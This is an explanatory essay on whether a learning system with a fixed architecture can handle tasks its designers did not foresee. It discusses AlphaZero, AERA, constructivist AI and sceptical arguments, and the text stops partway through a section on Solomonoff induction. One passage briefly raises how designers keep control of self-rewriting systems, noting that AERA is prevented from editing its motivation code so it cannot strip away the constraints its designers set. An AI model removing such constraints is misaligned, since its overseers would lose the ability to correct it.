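# Can a learner with a fixed architecture solve problems its designers did not foresee?

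## What the question asks

A learning system changes some of its stored values in response to experience, and so comes to do things that nobody explicitly programmed. In most such systems, the program that makes these changes stays as its designers wrote it. Researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about whether such a system can solve problems its designers did not foresee. Constructivists hold that it can handle only the kinds of problem its designers had in mind, and that general intelligence therefore needs systems that rebuild themselves. Their opponents reply that designers determine how a system learns but not what it learns, so a system could become generally intelligent without changing that program. Some sceptics argue that no algorithm can have open-ended ability, even one that rebuilds itself.

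"General" here means succeeding at many different kinds of problems, including kinds nobody prepared the system for. "Fixed" and "foresee" are harder to define because each has several meanings, and people who seem to disagree about machines are sometimes only using these words differently.

### Which parts stay fixed

An AI system has a fixed architecture if its structure and learning rule stay as the designers set them, though its stored values may change. The structure is the program's code or, in a neural network, the number of artificial neurons and the pattern of connections between them. The learning rule is the procedure by which experience changes the stored values. In a neural network, these values include the weights, which are adjustable numbers, one for each connection. Training sets the weights, and operators often freeze them when they put the network to use. The system also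 runs on a machine or interpreter, the hardware and basic software that carry out instructions, and it may use external memory and tools, such as files, databases and other programs. Any of these layers can stay the same while others change.

Two chess programs show the difference between fixing how a program plays and fixing how it learns. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes Stockfish, a world-champion program of the traditional hand-written kind. Stockfish scores a position $s$ as $v(s,w)=\phi(s)^{\top}w$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features that people devised, such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety, and $w$ is a list of weights. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. It then searches about 70 million positions a second, with hand-written rules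 for skipping unpromising lines, a book of openings and a precalculated table of perfect endgame play. The developers tuned the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic methods, so some of the weights don't come from human judgement, although the features do.

AlphaZero, which the same researchers built at the company DeepMind, has no such features. Its network computes $(p,v)=f_{\theta}(s)$: from a position $s$ it produces a probability $p$ for each move and an estimate $v$ of the final result, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead and arrives at improved move probabilities $\pi$. AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays against itself. When a game ends with result $z$ (a win counts 1, a draw 0, a loss −1), the learning rule adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

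$$l=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term grows with the error in the predicted result. The second grows as the network's initial move choice differs more from the search's result, and the last keeps the weights small. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. The architecture was fixed in the most literal sense, because $\theta$ changed greatly while the form of $f$, the formula for $l$ and the search procedure stayed the same.

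Language models, which learn to continue text, add further cases. Once a model's weights are frozen, only its input text changes from one use to the next. If an engineer lets it run programs and keep notes in a file, the weights stay frozen, but what the model does can depend on what it stored earlier. An agent that edits its own code goes further. It is typically a language model inside an ordinary program that decides when to call the model and what to do with its output, and the agent rewrites that program.

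| System | Interpreter | Learning rule | Structure | Weights | Memory and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written chess program | fixed | none during play | fixed | fixed after tuning | fixed opening book and endgame table |
| AlphaZero | fixed | fixed | fixed | change in training, then fixed | none outside its own search |
| Language model, frozen weights | fixed | fixed, no longer running | fixed | fixed | none |
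| The same model with memory and tools | fixed | fixed, no longer running | fixed | fixed | contents change |
| Agent that edits its own code | usually fixed | can change if the editable code contains it | code changes | often fixed | can change |

The bottom two rows are more similar than they look. Suppose a frozen model writes a new program to disk and then runs it whenever a certain problem comes up. Either the system has gained a new part, or a fixed system has gained new data, depending on where one draws the system's boundary. No experiment will settle where that boundary belongs. The self-editing agent also has a fixed layer, since something must execute the code the agent rewrites. A claim about what fixed systems can or cannot do is therefore incomplete without specifying which layer is fixed.

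### What designers may fail to foresee

Designers can foresee a task (chess), a class of tasks (two-player board games with no hidden information), a solution (a way of playing chess well) or a single action (a particular queen move in a particular position). Foreseeing one of these does not mean foreseeing the others. For example, a programmer who writes a sorting routine knows the solution completely but has never seen most of the lists it will sort.

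AlphaZero's designers knew the task but not the solution. They supplied the rules of each game, an encoding of the board and the legal moves, and a few settings such as a maximum game length, but nothing about how to play well. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that the program won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost six. It had learned about king safety and pawn structure by itself, whereas people had written them into Stockfish by hand. It also gave up pieces early for advantages that came only much later, which fits poorly with the conventional practice of counting material. The network's internal activity shows the same mixture of familiar and unconventional ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from that activity, although AlphaZero never saw a human game.

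Some of what the network learned was new to chess players generally. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the network's internal activity for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that helped another AI system learn and that carried information missing from human games. In one of their examples, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook on h5 and press the attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to c1 to regroup on the far side of the board, which looks slow but is the only plan that keeps the advantage. Four leading grandmasters studied positions like this, and the results suggest that they afterwards found more of AlphaZero's moves. Four players are a small sample for a claim about teaching,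 but the example is ample evidence that the network learned something its designers did not put there, since strong players would not have considered the plan.

AlphaZero is weaker evidence about unforeseen tasks. Silver and colleagues used the same network architecture and nearly the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), which *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, calls surprising. But they trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy cannot accept a Go board as input. The researchers also had to generalize the method themselves. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss and exploited the symmetries of the Go board. Neither assumption suits chess, so the researchers removed both. The learning procedure carried over from game to game, but within a class of tasks that its designers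 had chosen. Silver and colleagues wrote in 2018 that AI systems often failed at "even slightly modified tasks".

### New to the system, new to the developer

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines two terms that make the question more precise. "System-centric generalization" is the ability to handle situations that the system itself has not met. "Developer-aware generalization" is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. The distinction matters because developers can build their own knowledge into a system. For example, a 1960s program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, but its developer had worked out the abstract form of the puzzles and written the answer into the code. Chollet argues that in such a case the developer is the one solving the test.

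Chollet also grades generalization by its width. A program that plays noughts and crosses by listing every position does not generalize at all, and neither does a sorting routine with a proof of correctness, because their outcomes are certain. Local generalization covers new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalization covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the makers could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. He credits humans with it even on the developer-aware standard, since people today cope with situations that none of their ancestors met while the species was evolving. On this scale AlphaZero's chess is local, however original, because it meets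 new positions within the same task. Constructivists and their opponents disagree about the broad and extreme grades.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, because enough built-in knowledge or training data can produce skill at any given task. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, accepts such efficiency as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole notion reduces to it. Chollet's two kinds of generalization do not depend on that dispute, but they are awkward to apply to language models. A task may appear in training text that no developer has read in full. Success at it would not count as generalization under either of Chollet's definitions, even if it surprised the developers, because the system had already encountered the task.

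### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

Even before electronic computers existed, people doubted that a machine could do more than its maker foresaw. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave several replies, some stronger than others.

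Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence of originality in the machines of her day, but pointed out that this did not prove originality impossible. Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal machine: given enough storage and speed, it could imitate any other digital computer for which someone wrote the program. If any digital computer can originate something, then so could the Engine. The argument is sound, but it does not establish that any digital computer can.

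Turing answered the complaint that a machine can never do anything "really new" by saying that nobody can be certain his own original work was more than the growth of a seed planted by teaching. He answered the complaint that a machine can never take us by surprise by saying that machines often surprised him. He admitted that this was largely because he calculated carelessly, and he expected critics to credit the surprise to him and not to the machine. His better argument was that people wrongly assume a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once, and so they think nothing of value can come from merely working consequences out. AlphaZero's retreat to c1 supports this argument. The move followed from the rules of chess and the learning rule, both of which the designers knew, but nobody could have derived it from them by inspection.

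The argument shows that designers can write the rules without knowing which solutions or single actions the rules will produce. A constructivist can accept this and still maintain that the class of tasks is bounded in advance.

Turing also addressed an apparent contradiction in the idea of a learning machine. Its rules of operation should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, which seems to leave no room for them to change. He answered that these rules stay fixed and that learning changes only lesser rules with temporary validity. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. In AlphaZero, the formula for $l$ corresponds to the constitution and the weights to the statutes. Turing proposed to build such a machine as a simple "child" and educate it. He expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside but still able to predict its behaviour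 to some extent. He did not claim to have shown how far the education could go. He asked whether a machine could be like an atomic pile above critical size, so that one injected idea would set off a whole theory, and he described that passage as a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than an argument.

### Degrees of self-change

The constructivist needs "self-modification" to mean that a system changes its own program, structure or learning rule, not just its stored values. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, uses the word more narrowly, for the lowest of three levels, where a program rewrites its code without changing the underlying algorithm or getting better. Some computer viruses do this to escape detection.

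In Yampolskiy's scheme, self-improvement makes a system perform better while its overall method stays much the same. Genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions against a fixed measure of success, belong at this level. Gains tend to shrink, as in his example of a program that speeds up other programs and is applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. AlphaZero's training also fits this level, since one component optimizes a separate one.

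A recursively self-improving system would repeatedly replace its algorithm with a fundamentally different one, with each version better than the last at designing its successor. Inventing a faster kind of memory would qualify, but buying more memory would not. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example, and he considered it an open problem whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself. Some elements of a system may also be exempt from self-modification, which he calls bounded autonomy, following earlier work by Nivel and colleagues. Self-modification therefore comes in degrees, since a designer can allow it in one part of a system and forbid it in another.

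### Reach, design difficulty and control

With these terms, the dispute separates into three questions. The first, about reach, is whether a system whose program, wiring and learning rule never change can succeed at classes of task its designers did not foresee, or whether that requires self-modification. The second, about design difficulty, is whether a single general learner is harder to build than a collection of narrow systems, given that its designers must prepare it for problems they cannot list. The third, about control, is what designers can still know or guarantee about a system's behaviour once it finds solutions and takes actions that nobody anticipated, and how much they could still know or guarantee if it can rewrite itself.

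## The case that a system cannot outgrow its designers' foresight

Constructivists propose self-programming as the way for a system to go beyond what its designers foresaw. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, among others, think even this would fail, as do Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith in separate work.

### Constructionist and constructivist AI

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, built large AI systems by hand for almost two decades before becoming a constructivist. In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (2009), he calls this hand-building approach "constructionist" because the programmer acts as a construction worker. A team divides intelligence into parts such as vision, speech and planning, writes a software module for each part, and specifies how the modules exchange data.

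Two of Thórisson's examples come from his own research. One architecture gave Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO various skills, including playing board games with children. The other ran a simulated radio host that learned during a conversation to avoid interruptions and awkward pauses. Both worked, but their modules depended on particular data formats and on one another, so the programmers had determined in advance how far each module could change. Thórisson and his collaborators had also spent a decade on a method for building larger systems of this kind, which he judged to be only a linear improvement, at best, on ordinary software engineering. Bugs got worse as the systems grew, and the modules interacted in ways the developers found hard to understand.

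Hand-written systems also tend to break when they receive inputs outside the range their designers expected. In *A New Constructivist AI*, Thórisson (2012) doubts that adding modules would fix this. Attention, learning and analogy-making affect nearly everything a mind does, so he thinks they have to be built into the whole system rather than added as separate modules. He observes that no architecture up to that time had combined these features in a single system.

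Kristinn Thórisson's alternative is a "constructivist" system, which generates its own code and manages its own growth. The name refers to the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory that children construct their knowledge. In a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published as *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, he says such a system can "learn new tasks that its designer did not anticipate". Its designers supply a seed, the small program from which everything else is meant to grow. The seed contains "drives", which are the system's top-level goals.

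### The argument in steps

Thórisson does not present his case as a formal proof, but its steps are roughly these:

1. In a hand-built system, the designers decide what the inputs mean and which methods the system uses to reach its goals.
2. The system cannot inspect or revise those decisions.
3. Some tasks that the designers did not foresee require different meanings or different methods.
4. A hand-built system therefore cannot take on those tasks until its designers change it.
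5. A generally intelligent system must take on such tasks by itself.
6. A generally intelligent system must therefore be able to inspect and reprogram itself, starting from a seed with little built-in knowledge of any particular task.

The designers of a robot vacuum cleaner decide which sensor readings count as a wall and which count as the top of a staircase, and they write a response to each. If they forgot about spilled milk, the robot will drive through it and spread it over the floor. Nothing in its program represents the mess as a failure, so the robot won't look for a better method, and it has no means of finding one.

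The argument works well for the vacuum cleaner and for Stockfish with its hand-written features. It works less well for AlphaZero, which got its features and its way of playing from training. In the first step, "methods" covers both methods of doing a task and methods of learning one, and the argument needs both. An opponent can agree that designers fix the method of learning but deny that an unforeseen task requires a new one, because new stored values under the same learning rule may be enough. The third step assumes that a new method is required, which is the point the two camps disagree about.

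Thórisson bases that step on engineering experience. His "operating assumption" in the 2009 paper is that general intelligence is too complex for traditional software methods to reach, and his conclusions depend on that hypothesis being right. In the MIRI interview he again speaks of a hypothesis, but he also says that a system that cannot more or less bootstrap itself could not handle brand-new situations.

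He has also argued that a program designed for chess will probably stay confined to chess, because its designers did not consider the demands of a game like Go. AlphaZero is mixed evidence for this prediction. Its learning procedure carried over from Go to chess without any self-programming, but only after people adapted it by hand.

### How AERA works

The constructivists have built a system to show that their alternative is feasible, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture (AERA), described in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013). "Autocatalytic" means that the system's components produce and replace one another. "Endogenous" means that its behaviour results from its own operation and goals, so outsiders can instruct it but cannot control it directly. "Reflective" means that it records its own operation in a form it can analyse.

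AERA consists of a memory and an "executive", a fixed program that schedules and runs everything else. The memory holds observations, goals, predictions and small pieces of code called models. Each model links one pattern, A, to another pattern, B, which A is supposed to bring about. When an observation matches A, the model predicts B. When B is a goal, the same model produces A as a subgoal. For example, a model might link "a hand is holding the cube and the hand moves to the left" with "the cube moves to the left". AERA can use this model to predict what will happen to a cube in somebody's hand and to work out how to get a cube to the left side of the table.

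Models connect into chains, with the drives at the top and commands to the system's hands or voice at the bottom. Some drives, such as "keep operating successfully", describe nothing a sensor could detect. The programmers therefore write a few top-level models that tie each drive to something observable, such as a reward from the system's owner.

Every observation, goal and prediction in AERA carries a time interval, because the system has to act at the right moment as well as in the right way. Its models are very small so that it can add or remove one without upsetting the rest, and reuse the same model for many purposes. Thórisson points out in the MIRI interview that small pieces of code also take a predictable time to run. An earlier system, Loki, which took part in live theatre performances in Paris in 2005, showed him that software made of very many tiny components could run on ordinary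 hardware. He could not say whether a self-constructing system needs components that small.

Learning in AERA begins with a surprise. When a prediction fails, or the system reaches a goal that it had not predicted it would reach, AERA searches its recent observations for something that came earlier and might explain the event. It then writes new models that link the two. The working rule is that what comes first is the cause, so many of these models are bad guesses, and AERA has to weed them out by keeping score:

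$$\text{reliability}=\frac{e^{+}}{e+1}$$

Here $e$ is the number of predictions the model has made and $e^{+}$ is the number that came true. A model with two correct predictions out of two scores 2/3, while one with 200 out of 200 scores about 0.995. A new model therefore has less influence than a well-tested one, even if it has never been wrong. If a model's reliability falls below a threshold, AERA stops acting on its predictions but keeps testing them in the background. Below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes the model.

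Nivel and colleagues illustrate generalization with the example of their system, AERA, learning which bus goes to the university. It sees two yellow buses on line 19 arrive there with different number plates. It keeps "yellow" and "19" but replaces the number plate with a variable, since the plate seems to make no difference. Two more yellow buses, on lines 14 and 15, do not go there. AERA then forms a general rule that yellow buses do not go to the university, and an exception for line 19. All these rules and the memories of individual buses compete until further evidence eliminates the useless ones.

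AERA always has more possible inferences than time to carry them out, so it ranks them by urgency, how likely the result is to be true, and how much the model involved contributes to current goals. This ranking is AERA's form of attention, and there is no separate attention module.

AERA uses the same machinery for reflection. Whenever a model runs, the executive records the event in memory, and AERA processes that record like any other observation. It can therefore learn models about its own models, such as that one succeeds only after another has run. The researchers also implemented a more ambitious kind of self-control, in which a system monitors its own workload and adjusts the thresholds and priorities that govern its reasoning, but they did not use it in their demonstration.

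### The interview experiment

The demonstration was part of HUMANOBS, a project funded by the European Union. Nivel and colleagues built an agent, S1, on AERA and tested whether it could learn to conduct a television-style interview by watching people do it. Two people sat in separate rooms and saw each other as animated figures across a virtual table. Motion trackers recorded their head and arm movements, a speech recognizer transcribed their words, and another program analysed their intonation. S1 received all of this data in real time. It then replaced one of the people, first in one role and then in the other.

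| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer's task | get the other person to move objects | get the other person to talk about recycling the objects |
| Objects | coloured cubes and spheres | can, glass bottle, plastic bottle, cardboard box, newspaper, wooden cube |
| Language | a small set of sentence fragments | 100 words, with no grammar supplied |
| Observation | about 2.5 minutes, 17 turns | about 20 hours, 8,000 turns |
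| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

The seed contained basic commands (move hand, grab, release, point at), categories for the sensory data (object type, colour, the speaker's role, speech) and models of what the commands do. It also contained a few goals, including pleasing the interviewer, which the researchers defined as getting a "thank you" or a new question. For the second experiment, they added models that rewarded the interviewee for speaking and the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak.

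In the first experiment, S1 learned to point while saying "there" and to work out which object "it" referred to. S1 also learned to get objects moved by asking the other person, although its seed covered only moving things by hand. In the second experiment, it learned to put words in the right order, answer questions and take turns without long silences. The second experiment took 480 times as much observation as the first, which the researchers attributed to the far larger number of possible sentences.

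S1 was also tested in one situation it had never seen. It had watched an interviewer cut off the interviewee as the time limit approached. When S1 was the interviewer, the human deliberately gave unusually long answers to the first questions. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun, so it interrupted.

S1 learned an impressive amount from a small seed, but the design of the experiments makes its perfect score less informative than it looks. The researchers tested S1 only after it could accurately predict all the major types of event in the dialogue. They judged its errors themselves by inspecting videos, and supported this with a statistical search for sequences of behaviour that recur with similar timing. The two people S1 observed were developers of the system, and in the second experiment one of them was also its partner afterwards. Nivel and colleagues argue that S1's skills should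 carry over to other people because the developers were not actors and had no script. That is plausible, but they did not report a test with a stranger.

The bigger problem is that the researchers foresaw the interview task. They chose it, selected the kinds of sensory data it would involve and wrote rewards to suit it. S1 found the solution itself, as AlphaZero did in chess. The long-winded interviewee was a new situation within a familiar task. In Chollet's terms, this is local generalization or slightly more, whereas the constructivist needs at least broad generalization. Nivel and colleagues infer from AERA's domain-independent way of representing knowledge that S1 and its successors could apply to "a vast number of tasks and environments". To support this, they would need to test the same seed on a task unrelated to interviews.

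The experiment also does not show that S1 succeeded because it programmed itself. The researchers compared S1's timing with that of people and an older conversational agent, but did not train a conventional fixed learner on the same recordings. They also acknowledged that S1 learned only when something unexpected happened, had trouble with causes it could not observe, and had no curiosity to prompt experiments of its own.

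### Does the seed confine the system too?

The designers of a constructivist system such as AERA also write its seed, drives and executive. If anything designers fix limits a system to what they foresaw, then AERA is limited too. Constructivists have to explain why these fixed parts don't limit the system when a fixed learning rule does.

Nivel and colleagues accept that the fixed part sets limits, which is why they call the system's autonomy bounded. They deliberately prevent the system from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, because otherwise it might remove the constraints its designers imposed. Thórisson also expects a seed with given drives to grow in a fairly predictable way. But these limits apply to the system's goals. A drive specifies a goal without specifying how to reach it, and the executive contains general procedures for forming and testing models but no methods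 for particular tasks. The system learns the rest from its environment, where it can learn things its designers never knew.

This is a good answer for the seed, but it applies equally well to AlphaZero's objective and learning rule. If it shows that AERA can go beyond its designers' foresight, it shows the same for AlphaZero, at least in principle. If it doesn't, self-programming has not helped AERA go beyond that foresight.

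AERA nearly meets this report's definition of a fixed architecture. Its executive, which contains the rules for making new models, never changes. Only the contents of its memory change, although those contents are code. The fixed executive could limit what AERA learns about numbers. To relate one quantity to another, AERA fits one of a few simple templates that programmers wrote into the executive. It can combine the results in many ways, but it cannot write a new template. If a task depended on a relation that no combination could capture, AERA would never learn it, however much data it received.

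AERA and neural networks still differ. AERA's learned parts are explicit pieces of code that the system can examine and rearrange, while a neural network's knowledge is spread across its weights. AERA also keeps learning while in use, which Thórisson considers essential, whereas a network with frozen weights does not. These features could well make a system more adaptable. But the constructivist claims that general intelligence *requires* self-programming, and showing that would take a kind of task that systems with these features can master and comparable systems without them cannot.

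### Roitblat's anthropogenic debt

Thórisson separately objects to neural networks, and argued with Henry Minsky in a 2022 paper that the field's concentration on them was holding back progress. IIIM's *Computer Weekly*, a notice from the Icelandic institute that Thórisson directs, quotes his reasons. He says deep networks depend entirely on statistical representations, so they cannot reliably distinguish coincidental correlations from causal ones, and therefore cannot indicate to users when their output is fabricated. This objection concerns what networks learn, so it would stand even if they could rewrite themselves. It also applies in part to S1, which inferred possible causes from the order of events and learned its task by observation.

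Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, comes closer to the constructivist argument and applies it to language models and other generative systems. He argues that people do the difficult work before such a model starts. They choose the problem, the training data, the number and types of layers, the connections between them, the representation of words, the training task and the measure of success. They also give feedback and write the prompt. The machine's part is to adjust its parameters by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes them in whichever direction reduces the error. Roitblat calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt", and he thinks a generally intelligent system would have to end it by creating its own representations and standards of success.

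One of Roitblat's examples is the Bongard problem, a puzzle with two sets of six simple drawings. The solver has to say what all the drawings in one set have in common that those in the other set lack. A developer named Kharagorgiev trained a neural network on a million images built from 24 basic drawing units and reduced each puzzle to a choice between two images. The network then did passably well. Roitblat concludes that most of the intelligence in this system was Kharagorgiev's, much as Chollet says of ANALOGY. The criticism of Kharagorgiev's system seems right, because he had removed the open-ended part of the puzzle before giving it to the network.

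Roitblat also thinks that current models cannot switch to a new way of seeing a problem unless their designers have built in both approaches. His example is the mutilated chequerboard, a board of 64 squares with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover the remaining 62? One could try every arrangement, but an ordinary board already has more than 12 million. The quick solution is to see that each domino covers one square of each colour. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the mutilated board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes cannot cover it. Trying arrangements gives no hint of this idea, and no step along the way brings the solver measurably closer to it. In his view, current models can repeat such insights when people have published them.

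Roitblat's list of human contributions is accurate enough, but people can supply something without foreseeing what will come of it. Developers who have not read all of a model's training text can hardly have worked out everything a network could learn from it. A simple learning rule can also produce complex results, as AlphaZero's chess shows. Roitblat compares a model to a runner who drives to within a few feet of the end of a marathon and then walks across the line. The comparison is useful for judging who deserves the credit, but much less so for judging what a system can do once people have set it up.

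Humans depend on outside contributions too. Evolution supplied the brain's basic structure and drives, and other people supply language, schooling and most of the problems they work on. Roitblat can reply that humans still invent new representations, as Einstein did when he related mass to energy. This reply supports his case better than the list does, because it identifies something that machines should be unable to do if he is right.

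Roitblat makes this claim harder to test, however, by arguing that we can never tell from a model's success what caused it. A model might pass a reasoning test because it reasons or because its training data contained something similar, so passing alone doesn't show that it reasons. He is right about that, but the possibility of a shortcut is not evidence that a model took one. The most useful tests are therefore problems with no known answer, because there is no solution to copy. Roitblat predicted in 2025 that current models would fail at insight problems of this sort. AI companies have since credited their language models with new mathematical proofs, which counts against his prediction to the extent that people did not supply the decisive idea.

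### Uses that nobody can list

Thórisson and Roitblat both leave room for a future machine that does what present ones cannot. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that no algorithm could do it, so a self-programming seed would fail too. Their argument concerns affordances, which are the opportunities or obstacles that things present to an agent with a goal. An engine block normally houses an engine's cylinders, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, or a hard object with sharp corners for cracking coconuts.

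They argue that nobody could list all the uses of an engine block, because the uses depend on what else is available and what somebody is trying to do. New uses can't be deduced from old ones either, since the fact that an engine block can hold down paper doesn't imply that it can crack coconuts. They say an algorithm starts with a given set of symbols and rules and can reach only what these already allow. If the relevant property of the engine block is not among its symbols, it will never find the use that depends on that property. A program that rewrites itself has the same limit, because the rewriting also follows from the original symbols and rules. They conclude that AI research in its present algorithmic form cannot achieve general intelligence, which requires finding new uses. They think organisms can find new uses because organisms make and maintain themselves and so have goals of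 their own, which make some features of the world matter to them.

The premise about lists is plausible, but a program can find something without having a description of it in advance. Suppose a robot has ten possible motor commands and issues ten commands a second. A one-minute attempt at any task is one of $10^{600}$ possible command sequences. A short program can generate all of them, including every use of an engine block that the robot could carry out in a minute, even uses that nobody has a word for. If the robot can detect an open coconut, it can in principle discover that an engine block opens coconuts, without any symbol for "sharp corner".

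No robot could work through $10^{600}$ attempts. It would need good guesses about which to try first, and those have to come from its designers or from experience. But this is an objection about efficiency rather than impossibility, which makes it much weaker. A learning program also receives information from the world, so what it ends up with depends on its inputs as well as on its initial symbols and rules. The claim that everything was already contained in the program is therefore false for any system that learns from its surroundings.

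Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply more convincingly that the coconut robot succeeds only because somebody gave it the goal of opening coconuts and a way of detecting success. An organism can come across a use for something and acquire a new goal as a result. The argument is then about goals rather than uses, and the claim is that programs cannot acquire goals their designers did not ultimately give them. Even if that is true, a system with fixed top-level goals could still be very good at solving unforeseen problems.

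The argument also depends on the claim that people can find uses that no algorithm can. This does not follow from the claim that no algorithm can find every use, and people have not found every use of an engine block either.

The second claim does suggest an experiment, in which an artificial agent gets some objects and a goal that it can reach only by using them in a way absent from its training. If Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman are right, the agent should fail at problems that people can solve, and more training or computing power should not help. A weaker theory, that machines are merely inefficient at finding new uses, would predict gradual improvement. The experiment counts only if the sceptic says beforehand which uses are new. If the sceptic instead concludes from every success that the use was implicit in the training data, the argument predicts no observable failure and becomes a claim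 about what should be called intelligence.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of complex systems. In their sense, a complex system has elements whose interactions change over time. Energy constantly flows through it, its behaviour depends on context, and small differences can grow into large ones. It also does not keep returning to the same states in stable proportions, so a sample of its past behaviour may be a poor guide to its future. Weather systems, living organisms and the human brain are examples.

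On this argument, engineers could build a machine with general intelligence only by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software. They would need a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour and can run on a computer. No such model is possible for a complex system such as the brain, so no computer can have general intelligence. Training a network on data does not avoid the difficulty, because the trained network is itself a mathematical model, and it is reliable only while new cases resemble those it learned from. The same would be true of a network that redesigned itself.

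The weakest premise is that general intelligence requires emulating human intelligence. Stockfish and AlphaZero beat the best human players without emulating a grandmaster's brain. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that chess is a closed system with fixed rules, which is true, but they would still need another reason to think that open-ended tasks require emulation. The standard of prediction also seems too high. To hold a conversation, a machine has to produce one of many acceptable replies, not predict what a particular person would have said next.

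Unlike some others who make this kind of argument, they predict an observable failure, which is that machines will not master human language. Their reason is that each remark in a conversation changes the context for the next, so no sample of past conversations can represent all the directions a new one might take. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time and then decide which was which. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, judges took it for the human 73% of the time.

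That is awkward for Landgrebe and Smith, though five minutes of small talk leaves little time for a conversation to wander. They can still argue that machines will fail in longer, less predictable conversations, or in work where the situation keeps changing. That prediction can be tested, provided they say how long the conversation must be and what would count as mastering it.

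## The case that a fixed learner can be general

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that a program that rewrites itself is still bound by the symbols and rules it started with. People who think a fixed learner can become general agree that self-modification doesn't expand what a computer can compute, and they conclude that a fixed program loses nothing, in principle, by lacking it.

### The interpreter argument

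Suppose that at time $t$ a program has text $p_t$, stored data $d_t$ and input $x_t$, and that it may rewrite its own text. The interpreter that runs it works out the next text and data by some rule $I$:

$$(p_{t+1},d_{t+1})=I(p_t,d_t,x_t).$$

The interpreter $I$ stays the same when the text changes, so a system that includes $I$ is a fixed program whose stored values include code. AERA has this form, with its executive as $I$, and so does an agent that edits its own code.

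In the 1980s researchers designed programming languages to let a system rewrite its interpreter as well. Bas Steunebrink, who worked with Thórisson on AERA, describes them in an interview, MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. The design is a "reflective tower", in which each interpreter runs on another interpreter one floor up. A program can go up a floor, change how the interpreter there works, and come back down to run under the new rules. The tower is endless in theory, but on a real computer it has a top interpreter, which is a black box whose internal state no program can inspect. Steunebrink does not regret this limit, because he argues that if there were always another layer to inspect, the meaning of the machine's instructions would be circular or have no basis.

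His own system, Sleight, gets the effect of a tower from one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states, which he calls a "reflective bungalow". Sleight goes up a floor by taking a saved state off the stack and continuing from it, and goes down by putting the current state on the stack. A Sleight program can read and change its own source code, its variables and its list of unfinished function calls, and on a desktop computer it has about 50 million chances a second to do so. A program can easily cripple itself this way, but it cannot crash the virtual machine that runs it.

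For every self-modifying program there is a fixed program that behaves identically. Self-modification therefore does not make more things computable, and general intelligence cannot require it on that ground. But the fixed program might be just the self-modifying program bundled with its interpreter, which is what the constructivist wanted to build anyway. The result also does not show that AlphaZero's learning rule, or any other particular learning rule, could do the same job. A fixed program can be as narrow as Stockfish, which only plays chess.

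The argument also leaves out time and memory. Theorists usually study computation with the Turing machine, a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. Extra tapes do not let it compute anything new. But Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) point out in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that a machine with one tape can need the square of the number of steps that a machine with several tapes needs. A million steps may then become a trillion. Self-modification could make a similar difference. A program that replaces its slow routines with fast ones, or its learning rule with one that needs less memory or fewer examples, could far outperform a fixed learner that cannot store and run new routines.

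### A predictor for every computable pattern

It helps little to know that a suitable fixed program exists without some idea of what it should do. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a rule for learning that assumes almost nothing about what it will have to learn. The learner sees a string $x$ of 0s and 1s and has to predict the next bit. Solomonoff's rule considers every program that might have printed the string, and gives the short ones more weight:

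$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)} .$$

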